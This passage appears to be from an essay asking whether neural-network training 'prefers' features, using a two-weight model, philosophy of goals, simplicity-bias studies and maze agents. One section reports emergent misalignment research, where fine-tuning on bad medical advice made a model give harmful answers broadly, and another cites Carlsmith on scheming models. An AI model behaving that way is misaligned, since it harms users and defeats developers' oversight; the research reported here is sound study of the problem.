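We can still separate two influences on each update. The slope for a weight is the product of how fast the loss changes with the output and how fast the output changes with the weight. At the start of training in the two-weight model, when the right answer is +1, these factors are −2 and 1 for w1, which gives a slope of −2. For w2 they are −2 and 3, which gives −6. The −2 comes from the error and is the same for both weights, while the 1 and the 3 are the sizes of the inputs. So the error moves the output toward the right answer without favoring either feature.

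To check this, we can replace gradient descent with blind mutation. A program repeatedly changes both weights by small random amounts, drawn from bell curves centered on zero. It keeps a change if the loss falls and undoes it otherwise. Individual runs vary, but we can calculate where they end on average.

| How the weights change | Average weights at the end | Second feature's share of the output |
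|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.1, 0.3) | 9/10 |
| Random changes, equally large for both weights | (0.1, 0.3) | 9/10 |
| Random changes, three times as large for w1 | (1/2, 1/6) | 1/2 |
| Random changes, nine times as large for w1 | (0.9, 0.033) | 1/10 |

Random changes of the same typical size for both weights produce the same bias as gradient descent. The loss depends only on the sum w1 + 3·w2, so whether the program keeps a change depends only on how far the change moves that sum. How the movement is divided between the weights depends on the sizes of the random changes. If their typical sizes are s1 and s2, the final weights are on average in the ratio s1² to 3·s2². The data and the loss are the same in every row, and altering the sizes of the random changes is enough to remove or reverse the bias.

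In this model, then, the analogy holds even though gradient descent makes directed changes. But whether the bias is in the supply of options depends on what we count as an option. If we count changes to the weights, equal random changes supply both features equally, and the second feature gains because changes to its weight affect the loss more. If we count changes to the features' contributions to the output, the supply is biased toward the second feature, because the same random changes move its contribution three times as far as the first's. The loss is then neutral between the features, since it depends only on the total of their contributions.

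Biologists face the same choice of description when random genetic mutations produce some body forms more often than others. The argument from supply therefore doesn't refute the claim that training selects for availability. Both describe the same cause, but the argument from supply places it in the network and its inputs rather than in the loss.

A bias in supply can also do more than break ties. Suppose either of two mutations would help an animal. The first arises nine times as often, but the second helps twice as much and is therefore twice as likely to spread once it has arisen. If whichever spreads first shuts out the other, the more common mutation wins nine times for every two wins by the more helpful one, or about 82 percent of the time. A bias that only broke ties would have no effect here, because the second mutation is more helpful.

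An observer could easily mistake that result for a preference for the more common mutation. Giving up a better score is necessary for a preference but not sufficient, because an uneven supply of options can have the same effect without any ranking of them. If supply explains a network's bias, the bias may also persist when the less favored feature predicts slightly better, at least if training stops early.

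### The demand for a mechanism

In reinforcement learning, the supply of options matters more literally, because an agent is rewarded only for what it has tried. This came up in an online debate about shard theory, the proposal that reinforcement learning gives an agent many values that are active in different situations, rather than a single aim of maximizing reward. One participant argued that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) selects agents that maximize reward during training, so trained agents will probably keep maximizing something close to it. Another replied that claims like "SGD selects for X" are unconvincing without an account of the mechanism.

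The reply described an imaginary glitch in a strategy game that gives the agent a million points for performing a particular sequence of 300 actions. An agent that chose at random among ten actions at each step would perform the sequence about once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Gradient descent changes the weights only in response to what the agent has done, so the glitch has no effect on training, even though using it would earn the most reward. Knowing which behavior scores best is therefore not enough to predict which behavior training will produce.

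Both sides of the dispute about features need to describe a mechanism, and neither "training preferred color" nor "the architecture broke a tie in favor of color" does so. We can describe one completely in the two-weight model, where a shared error multiplies inputs of different sizes. Anyone who claims that an image classifier's architecture broke a tie has to identify the part of the architecture that favors color and show that color loses its advantage when that part changes.

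## The view that goals need no mind, and the test of returning after a disturbance

A process can have a goal even if its mechanism can be fully explained. An engineer can explain every part of a thermostat and still say that it aims to keep the room at 20 degrees. Some philosophers take this way of talking seriously and think that a process can have a goal without having thoughts. They think a regular outcome isn't enough to give it a goal, but they differ over what else it needs.

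### Goals as a way to predict

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can work from its physical makeup, or from what it was designed to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. Or we can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett calls the third method the intentional strategy. He holds that anything whose behavior we can predict this way, reliably and in many cases, really has beliefs and desires.

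The strategy works for people and most animals, and a little for much simpler things. An electrician protected Dennett's water pump by reasoning that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best one. Dennett contrasts such cases with the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. But we already knew that it would stay, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit. We learn nothing new about the lectern this way, so Dennett doesn't count it as a believer.

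Some talk of what training prefers resembles the story about the lectern. Carlsmith says openly that when he writes that SGD "prefers" a modification, he means that SGD will in fact make it, which roughly means that the modification lies in the direction in which reward rises most steeply. A preference in this sense can't help us predict the next step, because we have to work out the next step to learn what the preference is.

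To do better than that, the claim that "training wants color" would have to predict more than these networks' usual reliance on color. Dennett imagines Martians who can use physics alone to predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering shares. They would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. He thinks beliefs and desires describe patterns that survive such variations. So a goal that we attribute to training should let us predict where training will end up even if it starts elsewhere or something disturbs it along the way.

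"Training wants a low loss" meets this standard in the two-weight model. If the steps are small enough, we can predict that the loss will approach zero from any starting weights, without calculating the steps. "Training wants the second feature" meets it only if the model also comes to rely on the second feature from other starting weights.

Even if we can predict a system's behavior by attributing a goal to it, that may justify only a minimal kind of goal. Dennett calls a simple thermostat a degenerate case, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if attached differently. Gradient descent is at least as versatile, since it will lower almost any loss on any data. Dennett has also argued that we can fully understand natural selection only by treating it as an agent, "Mother Nature". Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*,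 objects that Mother Nature's beliefs explain nothing in this account, because she simply does what she desires. The same seems true of gradient descent, since attributing beliefs to it wouldn't improve our predictions once we know the slopes.

### Persistence and plasticity

Other philosophers look for goals in how a process responds to disturbance. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, takes two signs of goal directedness from earlier writers, chiefly the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance. Plasticity is the capacity to find that course from many different starting points. A torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship has both, because it corrects its deviations and can find the ship from many launch points.

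McShea explains both signs by what he calls a field, a large physical structure that surrounds something and guides it wherever it goes. A sea turtle swimming back to the beach where it hatched can correct for a current because the earth's magnetic field surrounds it. In *An externalist teleology* (2021), Babcock and McShea argue that the guidance always comes from outside, unlike Aristotle, who held that living things carry their goals in their inner natures.

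McShea argues that natural selection is goal-directed in this sense, though he denies that any intention guides it. One of his examples is the white-throated rail, a bird that flew from Madagascar to the island of Aldabra. The island probably had no predators, and the birds' descendants lost the ability to fly. Rising seas then covered the island and wiped them out. When the island re-emerged, the same species settled there again, and its descendants also became flightless. The lineage had reached the same end twice, and McShea takes the field to be the island's ecology.

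On this view, goal-directed processes can fail, as when a turtle never gets back to its beach. This partly answers Fodor's complaint that nothing would count as a failure of Mother Nature's intentions. McShea also excludes regular trends that result only from mathematics, probability or geometry, because no field directs them and they therefore have no goal.

A ball in a bowl is the hardest case for this view. The ball comes to rest at the bottom from any point on the rim and rolls back if someone pushes it. Nagel did not want to say the ball has a goal, so he required a mechanism, such as the governor that controls an engine's speed, that is more than the working of a simple natural law. McShea replies that a governor obeys natural laws too, and that nobody has a principled way to separate it from the ball. He accepts that the ball is goal-directed, but only to a very low degree. McShea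 and Babcock similarly question the sharp division between systems that can seek or prefer things and systems that can't.

Gradient descent seems much like the ball. At every setting of the weights, the slopes of the loss give a direction to move, as the magnetic field does for the turtle. McShea requires a field to be physical, and a loss surface is a mathematical object, though perhaps the stored data and the program that computes the loss are physical enough. More importantly, the slopes could lead to a low loss without leading to one feature rather than another.

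### Okasha's conditions

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, doubts that behavior can settle what a process aims at. A definition based on persistence and plasticity has to exclude a marble in a bowl, pick out one goal among the many results of a process, and explain how a salmon can be heading for its native stream when the stream has dried up. Okasha thinks no such definition has met all three requirements. He also warns that people see purposes everywhere from an early age, so the processes we call goal-directed may have little in common beyond our reaction to them.

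Okasha thinks that if goals are objective, the most promising sign of one is an internal state that represents the goal and helps produce the behavior. The system might compare this state with its actual condition and reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious.

Gradient descent fits this description well, since each step compares the network's output with a stored correct answer and reduces the gap. But that answer is a label such as "cow". The training program does not also store whether the network should rely on shape or grass. Under Okasha's suggestion, then, training has at most the goal of matching the labels.

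Okasha also asks when biologists may treat something as if it were an agent. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha thinks biologists are often justified in treating an evolved organism as an agent, but that treating natural selection itself as one often leads to confusion. The second practice resembles saying that training preferred color, which attributes the preference to the process and not to the trained network.

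Okasha argues that even an organism must have "unity of purpose" to count as an agent, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, which he takes to be the organism's fitness. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there, which makes a sheep more likely to eat it. This helps the parasite, which needs to get into a sheep, while the rest of the ant's behavior still serves the ant. A biologist who treated the ant as a single agent with one goal would misunderstand its behavior. Wilson replies that unity comes in degrees, since people with conflicting aims are still agents.

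Plain gradient descent is highly unified, because every step serves to lower the loss. Reliance on color could count as one of its subordinate goals only if it helped to lower the loss. In the two-weight model, relying on the second feature lowers the loss faster, but it has no advantage once the model fits the data perfectly.

### Pushing a network off its solution

We can test whether training shows persistence and plasticity by pushing a network toward the neglected feature, resuming training on the same data, and seeing whether the network returns to the favored feature.

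In the two-weight model, training that starts with both weights at zero ends at (0.1, 0.3), where the second feature supplies 90 percent of the output.

| Weights after the push | Loss after the push | Weights after more training | Second feature's share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1) | 0 | (0.7, 0.1) | 30% |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0% |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.36 | (0.64, 0.12) | 36% |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.81 | (0.19, 0.27) | 81% |

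The loss always returns to zero, but the second feature's share never returns to 90 percent. Each step still changes w2 three times as much as w1, so a different starting point usually leads to a different solution. By McShea's two signs, training in this model is directed toward a low loss but not toward the second feature, even though the bias is perfectly predictable when the weights start at zero.

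We can picture the solutions with zero loss as the floor of a long, level valley, and the network's weights as a ball resting on it. If we push the ball partway up the side, it rolls back down, though perhaps to a different spot on the floor. Almost any working training process passes this weak form of the test. In a stronger form, we push the ball along the floor, where the loss stays the same, and check whether it returns to where it started.

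The model does come back if we add the penalty w1² + w2² to the loss. It then ends at about (0.091, 0.273) from every row of the table, and the second feature again supplies 90 percent of the output. But each push along the original loss's floor now raises the total loss, so the model has again passed only the weak form of the test. The ranking that brings the model back also came from an engineer, who wrote it into the loss.

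Plain gradient descent can't pass the strong form, because the slope is zero everywhere on the valley floor and nothing moves the weights. Randomness is one thing that could move them. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), the researchers started networks at solutions that classified every training example correctly but did poorly on new ones. Ordinary SGD would have stayed there. When they randomly flipped labels during training with a probability of 0.2, the networks left these solutions and settled in flatter ones, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. One network began with 48 percent accuracy on new examples and ended within one percentage point of a normally trained network.

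*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss* (2021) describes the movement as a slow drift along the valley floor. The individual disturbances are random, but the drift has a definite direction. This fits McShea's proposal in *Freedom and purpose in biology* (2016) that goal-directed behavior arises when something is partly free to wander and partly directed by a larger field.

So training with noise can return to flat solutions from elsewhere on the floor, but not necessarily to the feature it first favored. Suppose we replace each weight in the two-weight model with a product of two weights and start all four at 0.1. Gradient descent with very small steps then gives the second feature about 97 percent of the output. A common measure of sharpness, the sum of the loss's curvatures along the individual weights, is 12 for a solution that uses only the second feature and 4 for one that uses only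 the first. Label noise should therefore slowly move this model from the second feature, which training favored, toward the first.

A test of whether a large network returns after a disturbance shouldn't require the original weights to come back. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) removed all randomness from training, made small changes to the weights at chosen times, and found that training trajectories were highly sensitive to initial conditions. Two runs could end with very different weights and still rely on the same feature, just as different finger movements can place the same order for shares.

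A stricter test would also block the usual route back to the bias. The researcher could permanently disable the units that a network uses to detect color and see whether training rebuilds the reliance on color through other units, even though shape would work equally well. A ball in a valley can't look for a way around a wall. If training rebuilt the reliance after many such changes, with no advantage in loss or ease of learning, the comparison with the ball would begin to fail.

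### Narrow and general misalignment

The closest experiment so far concerns large language models. Developers often fine-tune these models by training them further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make a model broadly misaligned, so that it gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a survey of experts, taken before the discovery became public, showed it was highly unexpected.

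In a follow-up, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied why models learn the general behavior when the data contain only the narrow one. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones.

It was difficult to train a model to be harmful only about medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. The model still became generally misaligned when one-sixth of the examples were bad, and when the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, it gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

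The researchers succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss based on how far the model's answers on non-medical subjects departed from the original model's. They measured this with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a weaker penalty, the model sometimes seemed harmless outside medicine but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made.

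The researchers made three pairs of narrow and general solutions. In one pair, they trained only a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. In the other two, they trained small sets of extra weights known as LoRA adapters. They then compared the solutions in three ways:

- To measure efficiency, they scaled the trained numbers up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, and usually did so with smaller numbers.
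- To measure stability, they added random noise to the trained numbers. The narrow solution's loss rose faster.
- To see whether the narrow solution would last, they removed the KL penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice. With both the steering vector and the adapters, the model went back to being generally misaligned.

The third comparison is a return test, which the general solution passes in McShea's sense. Training reached the general solution both from the original model and from a model that had already learned the narrow behavior.

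But this was the weak form of the test. Every question in the training data was medical, so "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about medicine" require the same answers throughout. Even so, the solution the model learned for the general rule has a lower training loss than the one it learned for the narrow rule. The penalty was keeping the model at a higher loss, and once the researchers removed it, training moved the model back toward the general solution.

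Two rules that require the same answers can have different losses. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that this might happen because the narrow model first has to recognize a question as medical and sometimes fails. The training loss, cross-entropy, penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.8, so its average loss is about 0.22. Suppose the narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.95 on 95 percent of questions, but only 0.01 on the rest. Its average probability is higher, about 0.90, but so is its loss, about 0.28. A reader objected that language models are surely good at telling whether a question is medical.

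The researchers also tested the reverse. When they added the KL penalty to a model that was already generally misaligned, it eventually learned the narrow solution. They didn't find this surprising, since the penalty puts strong pressure on the model. But it counts against the idea that training aims at general misalignment as such, because training moved toward whichever solution the current loss favored.

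A strong test would start from a narrow solution with the same loss on the medical data as the general one. The researcher would then continue training without the penalty and see whether the model became generally misaligned. It might, because the general solution also withstood noise better, and noisy training can drift toward such solutions. That result would be much harder to explain by a difference in loss.

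*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes a similar case in smaller networks. In grokking, a network suddenly becomes much better on new data long after it has fitted its training data almost perfectly. The paper explains this as a change from memorizing the examples to a general solution that is slower to learn but more efficient. The researchers predicted that a network that had made this change would go back to memorizing if they continued training it on a small enough data set, and it did. Here too, the result of training depended on the data, even after the network had found the general solution.

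These results bear on an assumption in Carlsmith's discussion of scheming. If SGD favors one kind of model over another, he writes, it may "find a way" to that model, perhaps because a network with so many weights offers many routes. With enough training, the order in which the model learned things would then stop mattering. Alternatively, an early solution could have a lasting influence on the final one. Carlsmith also gives a reason to doubt that SGD can always reach the model it favors. It can't jump to a better model, because each small change along the way has to improve the score. A model that cares about collecting gold coins during its current task might score better if it cared about gold coins forever, but it isn't clear that caring about them for slightly longer would help.

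In the misalignment experiment, SGD found a way, and learning the narrow solution first made no lasting difference. In the two-weight model, the starting weights permanently affect the result, because the loss doesn't favor one perfect fit over another. SGD therefore seems most likely to "find a way" when the favored model has a lower loss and a downhill path leads to it. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on SGD having a goal beyond that, since a ball rolling downhill can also reach the same place by many routes.

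## Where the bias comes from: optimizer, architecture, data or random seed

A training process includes an architecture, initial weights and data as well as an optimizer, so saying that SGD favors certain features attributes the bias to only one part of the process. If "the training process prefers color" is meant literally, we should be able to say which part has the preference, or how the parts could have it together.

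### Four ways to reverse the same bias

In the two-weight model, x2 is three times as large as x1 and supplies nine-tenths of the output at the end of training. Recording x1 in smaller units could make its values nine times as large, so that x1 = 9y while x2 is still 3y. Since the output divides in the ratio a² to b², the first feature's share would become 81/(81 + 9) = 0.9 and the second's would fall to 0.1. The bias would switch to x1 even though x1 still gives exactly the same information about the right answer, just as a length does in inches or in feet.

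An engineer can change the units of the data, or leave the data alone and build a fixed multiplier into the model, with the same result. Changing the optimizer or the initial weights can also reverse the bias.

| Ingredient changed | Change to the original model | Final weights | First feature's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | (0.1, 0.3) | 10% |
| Data | Record x1 in units that make it nine times as large | (0.1, 0.033) | 90% |
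| Architecture | Multiply the first input by nine inside the model | (0.1, 0.033) | 90% |
| Optimizer | Make the step size for w1 81 times the step size for w2 | (0.9, 0.033) | 90% |
| Initial weights | Start at (8/9, 0) instead of (0, 0) | (0.9, 0.033) | 90% |

Training reaches zero loss in every row if the steps are small enough. The changes to the data and the architecture are the same multiplication, performed either before the input enters the model or just after.

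Asking how much of the bias comes from each ingredient is therefore a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Researchers can still change one ingredient, hold the others fixed and see whether the bias changes, just as we can ask why one rectangle is larger than another of the same height.

### What random weights produce before training

Researchers can find out what the architecture contributes without the optimizer by skipping training. They give a network random weights, record which function it computes, and repeat this many times. If some functions turn up far more often than others, the optimizer can't be the reason, because the networks weren't trained.

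*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) did this with a small network that had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network could express almost all of them. If random weights produced each function equally often, ten billion randomly sampled networks would almost certainly all compute different functions.

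Some functions appeared many times. Their frequencies followed Zipf's law, by which the tenth most common function is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. On the fitted curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1 in 89, and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. No sample could confirm the rare end of that curve, but the bias among the functions that did appear was enormous.

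The common functions were simple. The researchers measured simplicity by listing a function's 128 outputs as a string and seeing how far a standard method could compress it. A function that always outputs 0 gives a string of 128 zeros, which compresses very well. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference. The researchers found a similar link between frequency and simplicity when they gave a convolutional network random weights and recorded how it labeled 1,000 photographs.

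They explain this with a result from information theory. If a function has complexity K, the probability that random weights produce it is at most 2^(−aK + b), where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, ten more units of complexity lower this limit about a thousandfold. The result implies that any large bias must favor simple functions, but it doesn't prove that a network is biased.

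These experiments leave open whether training finds the same functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples almost evenly from the weights that fit the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). For each comparison, they trained between ten thousand and a million networks from different random starting weights, usually stopping each one as soon as it classified every training example correctly. They then had each network label the same set of new examples, and counted two networks as having learned the same function if all their labels matched.

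They compared how often training found each function with how often randomly sampled weights that fit the training data would produce it. They couldn't do this sampling directly for networks of realistic size, so they estimated the sampling probabilities with Gaussian processes, statistical models that match infinitely wide networks exactly and wide ones approximately.

The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several architectures and for data that included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. They also agreed when the researchers replaced SGD with variants such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from how weights determine functions, and that the optimizer makes only smaller, "second order" differences. For example, changing the number of examples in each training step altered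 which functions Adam found, but changing the step size could offset this.

In the two-weight model, gradient descent and random sampling agree exactly. Suppose we draw both weights from the same bell curve centered on zero and keep only the pairs that fit the training data, w1 + 3·w2 = 1. These pairs average (0.1, 0.3), so the second feature supplies 90 percent of the output on average. If we instead draw starting weights from the same bell curve and run gradient descent, it moves each pair straight toward the line of perfect fits without changing its position along the line. The trained weights therefore have the same distribution as the random pairs we kept.

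This agreement would not hold with another optimizer, such as signed gradient descent, though the second feature would still be favored. Signed gradient descent moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. From (0, 0), it ends at (1/4, 1/4), where the second feature supplies 75 percent of the output instead of 90.

A procedure that guesses weights at random and discards those that don't fit the training data has no preference among those that do. If training mostly finds the same functions as this procedure, we don't need to attribute a preference to the optimizer to explain them. The bias is then in which functions random weights tend to produce, much as mutation in evolution can produce some variants more often than others before selection acts.

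This evidence concerns simple functions in general. It doesn't show whether a network will favor color or shape, because a network could use either in a simple or a complicated way. Mingard and colleagues also usually stopped training as soon as the network fit the training data perfectly, so their comparison mostly leaves out the slow drift toward flatter solutions that noisy training can produce later. That drift depends on the optimizer, so a network trained for much longer might owe more of its bias to SGD.

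### Changing the activation function

If the bias lies in how a network's weights determine the function it computes, engineers should be able to change the bias by changing the architecture. The activation function, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs, is a convenient part to change. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

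If a single unit takes one input between 0 and 1 and uses ReLU, the graph of its output has at most one bend, however large its weight is. If it uses a sine wave instead, its output goes through about a sixth of a cycle when the weight is 1 and almost five cycles when the weight is 30. The same random weights therefore tend to produce simpler functions with ReLU than with a sine wave, especially when the weights are large.

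*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) describes two earlier studies by Damien Teney and colleagues. In the first, from 2024, they found that the choice of activation function can strengthen or weaken the bias toward simple functions. In the second, from 2025, they had networks learn new activation functions and found that different tasks benefited from different strengths of bias.

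Chang and colleagues tried a similar change on CLIP models, large models that match images with text. In the convolutional versions, they replaced ReLU with a variant that rounds off its sharp corner by an adjustable amount. They then measured the ratio of the model's response to gradual changes across an image to its response to fine detail. By their definition, a higher ratio means a stronger bias toward simple patterns.

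In one model, the ratio rose from 1.59 with ordinary ReLU to 2.42 with the smoothest variant, as the response to fine detail fell by about a third and the response to gradual changes stayed almost the same. In a deeper model, the ratio rose from 0.57 to 1.34, though not at every step. In a Transformer version, the ratio also changed when LayerNorm, which rescales the activity in each layer, was adjusted instead.

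An older measure of simplicity bias hardly changed in the first of these models, staying at 0.31 or 0.32. Chang and colleagues argue that this measure doesn't distinguish a bias toward simple functions from a weak response to everything. They may be right, but whether the bias changed then depends partly on how one measures it.

Rounding off the corner in ReLU changes how strongly a network is biased toward gradual patterns, but it changes neither the loss nor the optimizer's update rule. This is better explained by the same rule having different effects in different networks than by a preference of the optimizer. Chang and colleagues note, however, that gradient descent can reinforce the bias.

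### Two architectures, the same features

If architecture is the main source of the bias, different architectures should favor different features when they learn from the same data. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared two common architectures, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) and the Transformer, in more than 50,000 training runs. An MLP is a stack of fully connected layers. A Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in an input sequence.

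Paren used artificial features called parities. Each feature is a string of bits, and the network has to learn which bits matter, which is about half of them. The answer depends on whether those bits contain an odd or an even number of 1s. For example, if only the first and third bits matter in the string 1011, they contain two 1s, an even number.

Longer strings make the feature harder to learn because more sets of bits could matter, with 6 sets for 4 bits and 924 for 12. Paren could therefore set a feature's availability by the length of its string, and set its predictivity separately by making the feature uninformative in some examples. This avoids the circularity of inferring availability from which feature the network ended up using.

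When there was only one feature and no noise, both architectures reliably learned features of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples. With 80,000 examples and the same 10,000 training steps, the MLP could learn features of 22 bits. The Transformer got worse, answering only 74 percent of new cases correctly at 16 bits and doing no better than chance at 18. When Paren gave it ten times as many steps, it learned the 18-bit feature perfectly. Much of the difference was therefore in how fast the Transformer learned from varied data, not in what it could eventually learn.

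With noisy features, the Transformer lost less accuracy than the MLP as the features became less predictive, but it lost more as the strings got longer. The MLP often memorized the noisy training examples instead of learning the parity.

But the two architectures behaved much more alike when they could use either of two features. Paren trained them on data where one feature had 8 bits and a predictivity of 85 percent, and the other had between 6 and 12 bits and a predictivity between 50 and 100 percent. Small differences remained, but with at least 80,000 examples both architectures learned to use the better feature in every case. So architectures that differ in which features they learn easily don't necessarily rely on different features when several are available.

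The results also depended on the amount of data. In one data set, five features ranged from a 4-bit feature with 60 percent predictivity to a 12-bit feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, a small Transformer reached almost 78 percent accuracy, far above the best MLP. With much more data, the MLPs did better.

These differences cannot all be attributed to architecture. At the same width setting, the Transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP. It trained with weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, and with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, while the MLP used neither. Its step size was a third of the MLP's, and it used a slightly different version of Adam. In the experiment with two features, Paren increased the Transformer's training steps along with the data but kept the MLP's fixed.

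Paren acknowledges that the results reflect the architectures together with these other choices. Strictly speaking, the study compared two training processes. A researcher could measure how much of the result was due to attention by giving both networks the same regularization and optimizer and matching their sizes, though Paren argues that no single way of matching them would be clearly fair.

### The maze agents that seemed to prefer color

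A well-known example of a bias toward color comes from reinforcement learning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then put it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there.

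Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that shrinking the images to the agent's resolution made the lines disappear about half the time and the gems about 20 percent of the time, so in many of the original tests the agent couldn't have detected the red line. They built a simpler maze without this problem, and the first agent they trained in it still chose the yellow gem.

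Next, they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the random choices in a training run. Most also went for the yellow gem, but several showed no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line, as if they now preferred shape to color.

The explanation seems to be how computers store images. The agent received each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so the agent could learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid alone. On a black background, the grid it uses affects which objects it can detect in the tests.

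| Grid the agent relies on | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Detects both | Detects only the gem |
| Green | Detects only the gem | Detects both |

An agent that relies on the green grid will go to the yellow gem in the first test because it cannot detect the red line. In the second test it can detect both objects, and it may choose the line because of its shape. The same agent would then seem to prefer color in one test and shape in the other.

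To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents were roughly evenly split, and many had no strong preference. Those that favored the green line also tended to favor the yellow gem over the red line. This correlation accounted for 56 percent of the variation between agents, less than the researchers had expected.

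Some of the results don't fit the explanation. One agent favored the green line over the red line, and the red line over the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained agents to find a red line on a black background, which shows up in only one grid, so they expected no confusion between color and shape. But when those agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each. The researchers don't know why.

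Even so, the study gives good reason to distrust the label "prefers color to shape". In the original training mazes, being yellow, being bright in the red grid and being bright in the green grid occurred together. As with Fodor's frog, observers used their own terms to describe what the agent was responding to, and a different description predicted its behavior better.

Changing the seed alone could change the result. The architecture, the optimizer and the training task were the same for all 100 agents, so none of them can explain why one agent relied on red and another on green. Here, something like Rescher's coin toss seems to have broken the tie at random. We can't attribute this to the initial weights alone, though, because the seed also determined which mazes each agent trained in. The data could also make one outcome more likely. With the original textured backgrounds, whose colors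 are unevenly spread across the three grids, the red and green lines gave quite different results.

How much the seed matters depends on the rest of the training setup. Suppose we start the two-weight model from random weights and test it on the conflict case, where the features point to different answers. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, practically every run follows the second feature. That share falls to about 80 percent at a standard deviation of 0.5 and about 66 percent at 1. At 0.5, a researcher who trained only three models would see all three follow the second feature about half the time, and could easily conclude that the seed made no difference.

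Some behaviors are so rare that a hundred training runs could miss them. Among 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to find a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly favored a white gem over a yellow line.

Maze agents don't always prefer color. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects in three colors and four shapes, then tested them in mazes that each contained two objects. When agents had trained on a single goal, its shape usually influenced their choices more than its color. The objects, mazes and training settings all differed from those in the earlier studies that found a color bias, so we can't tell which difference reversed it.

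Brown and Young also trained some agents on one object and then on another. These agents often kept pursuing features of the first object, even when those features were irrelevant to the second goal. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the training order could change the agent's choices considerably. So the bias can depend on the order of the data as well as its content.

These agents come closer to having preferences than anything discussed so far. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that the agent's choice between two objects depended only on the difference between their scores. With a difference of 1, for example, the agent should choose the higher-scoring object about 73 percent of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, even though training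 had not rewarded this kind of consistency.

But these rankings are properties of the trained agents, since the same algorithm produced agents with different rankings when they trained on different objects. A preference in the stricter sense also requires more than a consistent ranking. To test the rest, a researcher could put the higher-ranked object farther away. Each extra step in these mazes reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 points, so this would show how much reward the agent would give up to reach that object.

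### Biases that engineers chose

The preference may belong to the people who designed the training process. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg discusses the claim that learning algorithms must contain values because data alone can't determine which conclusions to draw. He takes this as a claim about the engineers who design algorithms, and sets aside the choices of the algorithm itself, "whatever that might mean".

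Sterkenburg borrows a distinction between reasons that motivate a choice and reasons that justify it. A politician who owns a nursing home might vote to expand healthcare for the elderly because it will make him money. He might still justify his vote by pointing to inequalities in healthcare, which could be a good reason for it. Likewise, an engineer might choose a convolutional network because the code was already available, and later point out that it suits photographs. The justification may be correct, but it doesn't show that the engineer wanted the network's bias.

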